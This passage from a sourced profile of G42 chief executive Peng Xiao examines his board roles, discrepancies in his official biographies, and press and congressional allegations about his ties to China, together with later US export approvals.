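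| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founding trustee | Since the board began | Research and teaching in AI | Developed the Arabic language model Jais with a G42 company in 2023 |
| M42, chairman | M42 launched in April 2023 | Runs hospitals, clinics and laboratories | G42 formed it with Mubadala |
| Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, chairman | In post by February 2026 | Hospital | Part of M42 |

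The clinic's biography dates the university's launch to October 2018, though most accounts put it in 2019. Xiao said at GITEX that its model-building programme splits its resources equally between alignment and making models more capable. That would be an unusually high share for alignment, but he did not explain what he counted as alignment.

Xiao's two healthcare chairmanships largely extend his main job, since overseeing M42 is already part of running G42. His council seat, however, gives him a say in public decisions from which his employer can profit, because the AIATC helps decide how Abu Dhabi invests in AI and G42 is the emirate's leading AI company. Because Al Mubarak also sits on both bodies, the council is poorly placed to check G42 independently.

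Xiao's connection with MGX and World Liberty Financial is less clear. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment firm for AI, launched in March 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners. The July 2026 export rule also promises a sympathetic review of its licence applications. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump's family. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website discusses the company's dealings with Sheikh Tahnoon and identifies Xiao as G42's chief executive. Running G42 does not in itself give Xiao a role at either firm, so neither belongs on the list of Xiao's confirmed posts.

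## How official biographies, the press and US officials describe the career

Most descriptions of Xiao on conference and company websites are versions of one text. It praises Xiao as a leader who builds "breakthrough products", outlines the job at G42 and covers the whole earlier career in a few lines about MicroStrategy. Versions appear on the websites of SALT (which runs investment conferences), ADIPEC (an energy trade fair in Abu Dhabi), MBZUAI (the AI university where Xiao is a trustee), and the two healthcare organisations Xiao chairs, Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi and M42.

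None of the five biographies has a named author or a date. SALT's is probably older than the clinic's and the university's, because it uses the name Facebook where they use Meta, the name Facebook's parent company took in October 2021.

| | SALT | Cleveland Clinic and MBZUAI | ADIPEC and M42 | MicroStrategy's filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before G42 | "A decade" in enterprise software | "A decade" in IT and enterprise software | "A decade" in enterprise software | 15 years and 8 months at MicroStrategy |
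| Titles | Senior executive vice president, chief technology officer and chief information officer, given together | Same | Same | Chief information officer 2006–2012, the other two titles 2012–2014 |
| Research and development | Led it for the "entire product portfolio", with over 1,000 engineers | Led it for the "product portfolio" | Not mentioned | Chief technology officer for two years; no count of engineers found |
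| Named partners | Facebook, eBay, Citigroup, PayPal, Alibaba | Meta, eBay, Citigroup, PayPal | None | None found |

Xiao worked at MicroStrategy for more than fifteen years, was a vice president or higher for eight and a half of them, and was chief technology officer for about two. No period in the filings lasts exactly ten years. He was never chief information officer and chief technology officer at the same time. He held all three titles, but a reader would easily assume that he ran product development for a decade.

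All five versions leave out Pegasus. They go from MicroStrategy, which Xiao left in December 2014, to G42, which began in 2018, so more than three years are missing.

Only SALT's version lists the Chinese company Alibaba as a partner. No source found confirms or contradicts that partnership, or explains why the later texts omit it. The sentence about partners begins "Over the years" and gives no dates, so it could refer to work at MicroStrategy, Pegasus or G42. Facebook is the only partner with some outside support, because Tech Monitor reported that MicroStrategy had developed its PRIME service partly through work for Facebook.

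### How business rankings use the official text

Gulf Business lightly reworded the official biography for Xiao's entry in a 2025 list of chief executives. It changed "a decade" to "over a decade", which is more accurate, and added two G42 projects, Stargate UAE and a London subsidiary for Europe and the UK. In June 2026, BusinessToday mistakenly wrote that Xiao had held all three posts during a decade "at MicroStrategy". These rankings therefore do not independently confirm the biographies.

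Other rankings give Xiao personal credit for what G42 has done. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) calls him "responsible for" the $1.5 billion Microsoft partnership, and AI Magazine wrote that he "orchestrated" it. The two entries share several phrases, including one about supercomputing clusters "in the desert", so they probably have a common source. AI Magazine credits the group with launching Jais, the Arabic language model, under Xiao's leadership, whereas Technology Magazine says he helped develop it. Neither describes any technical work he did on the model.

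Forbes Middle East ranked Xiao first among the region's technology chief executives in February 2026. According to the announcement carried by Zawya, the criteria include the company's size, its performance over the past year and the deals it has announced. These criteria favour whoever runs a large, state-backed group in a year of huge data centre projects, so the ranking is good evidence of G42's importance but not of how well Xiao manages it.

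### The New York Times report and Xiao's reply

Investigative reporters have focused on the years and connections that the official biography omits. On 27 November 2023 the New York Times published *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, in which Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong described a US campaign to make G42 cut its links with Chinese companies. A dozen people familiar with the talks told them that the Biden administration had raised concerns, including about G42's leadership, and had mentioned possible sanctions.

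Unnamed US officials also told the reporters that the CIA had produced a classified profile of Xiao. The article described the profile's conclusions as "unclear". The profile's existence alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since intelligence agencies profile many foreign figures simply because their governments have to deal with them, and the White House was by then discussing G42 directly with Sheikh Tahnoon. According to Mazzetti and Wong, US agencies had begun looking more closely at Xiao around 2020, when Washington was considering selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE and wanted to keep the technology away from China.

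The reporters found very little online about Xiao's background, which they considered rare for the head of a prominent company. Xiao's LinkedIn page correctly gave the MicroStrategy dates as 1999 to 2014 but listed the job as chief technology officer for the whole period. Asia Times may have taken its wrong date for that appointment from this page.

Their most serious claim about Xiao's own work concerns ToTok, a messaging app that US intelligence considered an Emirati spying tool. They reported that a company led by Xiao "had a hand in" operating it. A 2019 American intelligence assessment found that Pax AI, which Xiao ran according to the article, stored the app's data. This links Xiao to the app more directly than the unconfirmed report that Pegasus became Pax AI. But the assessment is classified, and the article describes no decision by Xiao about the app or its data.

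The article also included praise from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chip company Cerebras, who called Xiao "a visionary" and said that no US official had raised concerns about G42 with him. Feldman knew Xiao from working with him, but he also had a commercial reason to praise him, since Cerebras was building a $100 million supercomputer with G42.

G42 declined to let the Times interview Xiao and did not answer questions about specific Chinese partners. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, said in a statement that G42 complied with US rules and had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its technology infrastructure.

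Xiao responded in person two days after publication, at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi. Gordon reports that Xiao had seen the article but had not "finished reading" it, because "something more important happened". Xiao accepted responsibility for protecting any data that American partners shared with G42, but acknowledged that the company loses "that type of control" once data or models reach its customers. This candid answer leaves much of the American concern unresolved, because officials feared that technology would pass through G42 to somebody else.

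Xiao also confirmed the article's claim, again from US officials, that he had given up American citizenship to become an Emirati. The change is therefore well established, though neither article dates it. Xiao said he made it because of the importance of the work in the UAE, and that he had come "almost nine years ago" to answer a "call to action" from the country. Counting back from November 2023 puts his arrival around the beginning of 2015, soon after he left MicroStrategy. This is the best evidence found for when he moved to the UAE. Gordon's account includes no comment from Xiao on the CIA profile, Pegasus or ToTok.

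### The Wire China's study of company records

The Wire China followed on 3 December 2023 with an article based largely on corporate records, which readers can check much more easily than the claims of unnamed officials. Besides Xiao's post at Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary, the magazine found him listed as vice chairman of Guangzhou HeyGears Technology, a 3D printing company in which G42 invested in 2019. No official biography mentions either post.

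The records also show that Li Xiaoxu was both general manager of one of G42's two Chinese subsidiaries and supervisor of the Beijing subsidiary of Pegasus, another of Xiao's companies. Zhou Xiaodong, the chief technology officer of G42's data-analysis company Presight, had worked at MicroStrategy and Pegasus. Zhang Xiaoping, who ran both of G42's Chinese subsidiaries, had been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in China.

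These connections are real, but their meaning has to be inferred. A board seat shows a formal role and usually some influence, but it does not show that Xiao passed technology to anyone, and hiring former colleagues is normal. The Wire China quoted Matthew Pines, a cyber security executive, who warned that G42 "may be a loophole" through which China could get technology, but the article did not document a transfer. The magazine also reported that it had found no link between Xiao and Neuxnet, a newer company started by the founders of the Chinese app behind ToTok.

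G42 told The Wire China that it worked with companies that shared its values and that its clients' response had been "overwhelmingly positive". The published part of its answer did not address Xiao's posts.

### The House committee's request for export controls

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 3 January 2024. He asked her department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on the list, and the government often refuses to grant one.

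In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released six days later, Gallagher alleged that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with" a large network of companies in the UAE and China. He wrote that these companies developed dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and "materially support" human rights abuses and China's military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces.

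Public records support the first part of this accusation, that Xiao had posts in companies in both countries. For the much more serious second part, Gallagher cited "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he neither identified nor quoted in the letter. His examples were Xiao's leadership of Pegasus and the post at its Beijing subsidiary, for which he credited The Wire China. Seven of the 13 companies on Gallagher's list had appeared in that magazine's article a month earlier. Five of the others are Chinese companies with "DarkMatter" in their names, and Gallagher gave no evidence in the letter, beyond the name, that they belong to the Emirati firm.

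Gallagher also pointed to Xiao's connection with Eric Xing, who founded the American AI company Petuum and worked with Xiao at MBZUAI. He wrote in the letter that both men held "executive leadership positions" at the university, but Xiao is a trustee, normally a supervisory role. Gallagher asked the department to investigate whether Xiao and G42 were using these relationships for "illicit technology transfer", although the letter included no evidence that this had happened.

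In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, G42 "categorically" denied the article's and the letter's allegations of ties to the Chinese government and military. It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies and called them standard practice. Cabral (2024), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, treats this as also denying the claim about Xiao's network, although the statement does not discuss any of the companies where Xiao held posts.

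G42 also said that its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been "not to engage with Chinese companies", and referred readers to Xiao's December 2023 interview with the Financial Times. That is hard to reconcile with The Wire China's findings that in 2023 a $10 billion fund set up by G42 hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com to run its Shanghai office and bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance. G42 might answer that investments are different from technology partnerships, but it did not make that distinction in its statement.

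When G42 said in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, Gallagher welcomed the reduced "investment exposure", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). But that July, after Microsoft invested in G42, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated its claim about Xiao almost word for word as background to a new letter, in which lawmakers requested an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China. No public version of such an assessment has come to light.

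### The Senate Banking minority staff report

The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee criticised Xiao again in June 2026, in *American National Security for Sale*. The report is not a finding of the full committee. It mainly covers Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and the US policy decisions that later benefited the UAE. The staff suggest the purchase and the decisions may be connected but do not claim to have proved it.

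Xiao appears in only a few sentences, as G42's "shadowy CEO". The footnotes to the description of his background lead to the New York Times article and to Gordon's report of Xiao's reply. The staff went further than their source, writing that Xiao "previously ran" ToTok, when the Times had reported only that a company he led was involved in operating it. They also wrote that Xiao "deepened ties with Beijing", citing G42's relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI. Those business relationships are well documented, but calling them ties with the Chinese government is an inference.

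The staff report adds that Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined the board of World Liberty Financial after Sheikh Tahnoon's investment, citing a January 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. If this is right, Xiao had a conflict of interest, because he sat on the board of a company linked to the president's family while G42 was seeking American chips. The appointment is unconfirmed, since no company document or official biography found mentions it. The report does not describe anything Xiao did as a director, and no response to it from Xiao or G42 has been found.

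The staff also cite a Financial Times report that US intelligence had caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. This allegation, the gravest against the company, comes from intelligence that the public cannot examine, and the staff do not attribute the transfer to Xiao personally.

### Whether later US approvals answered the claims

The US government has since moved in the opposite direction from Gallagher's request. The committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks cleared G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. The committee's reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considered Xiao.

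The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 that November. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continued monitoring. These conditions address part of the concern about the company, the risk that chips or computing power might reach China in future. The statement does not mention Xiao, the ToTok allegations or Gallagher's letter.

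The published reasons for the July 2026 rule that removed most of G42's licence requirements concern the UAE as a military and commercial partner. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) provides for case-by-case assessments of other companies seeking controlled goods, including their "compliance capabilities and track record", but contains no such assessment of G42. The rule also keeps the restrictions on particular users, including the Entity List, so the Commerce Department could still add G42 to that list if it came to believe the allegations.

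Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected on the day of the announcement. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she complained that G42 was getting the chips "despite reported concerns" about technology reaching China and demanded that Commerce officials testify.

US officials may have examined the claims about Xiao in secret. The headline of NDTV's summary of the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation refers to a CIA mission that "cleared" the UAE's path to advanced AI, which suggests that intelligence work influenced the decision. The approvals show that two parts of the US government judged the risk of dealing with G42 differently, but they are not a public finding that the allegations about Xiao were false.
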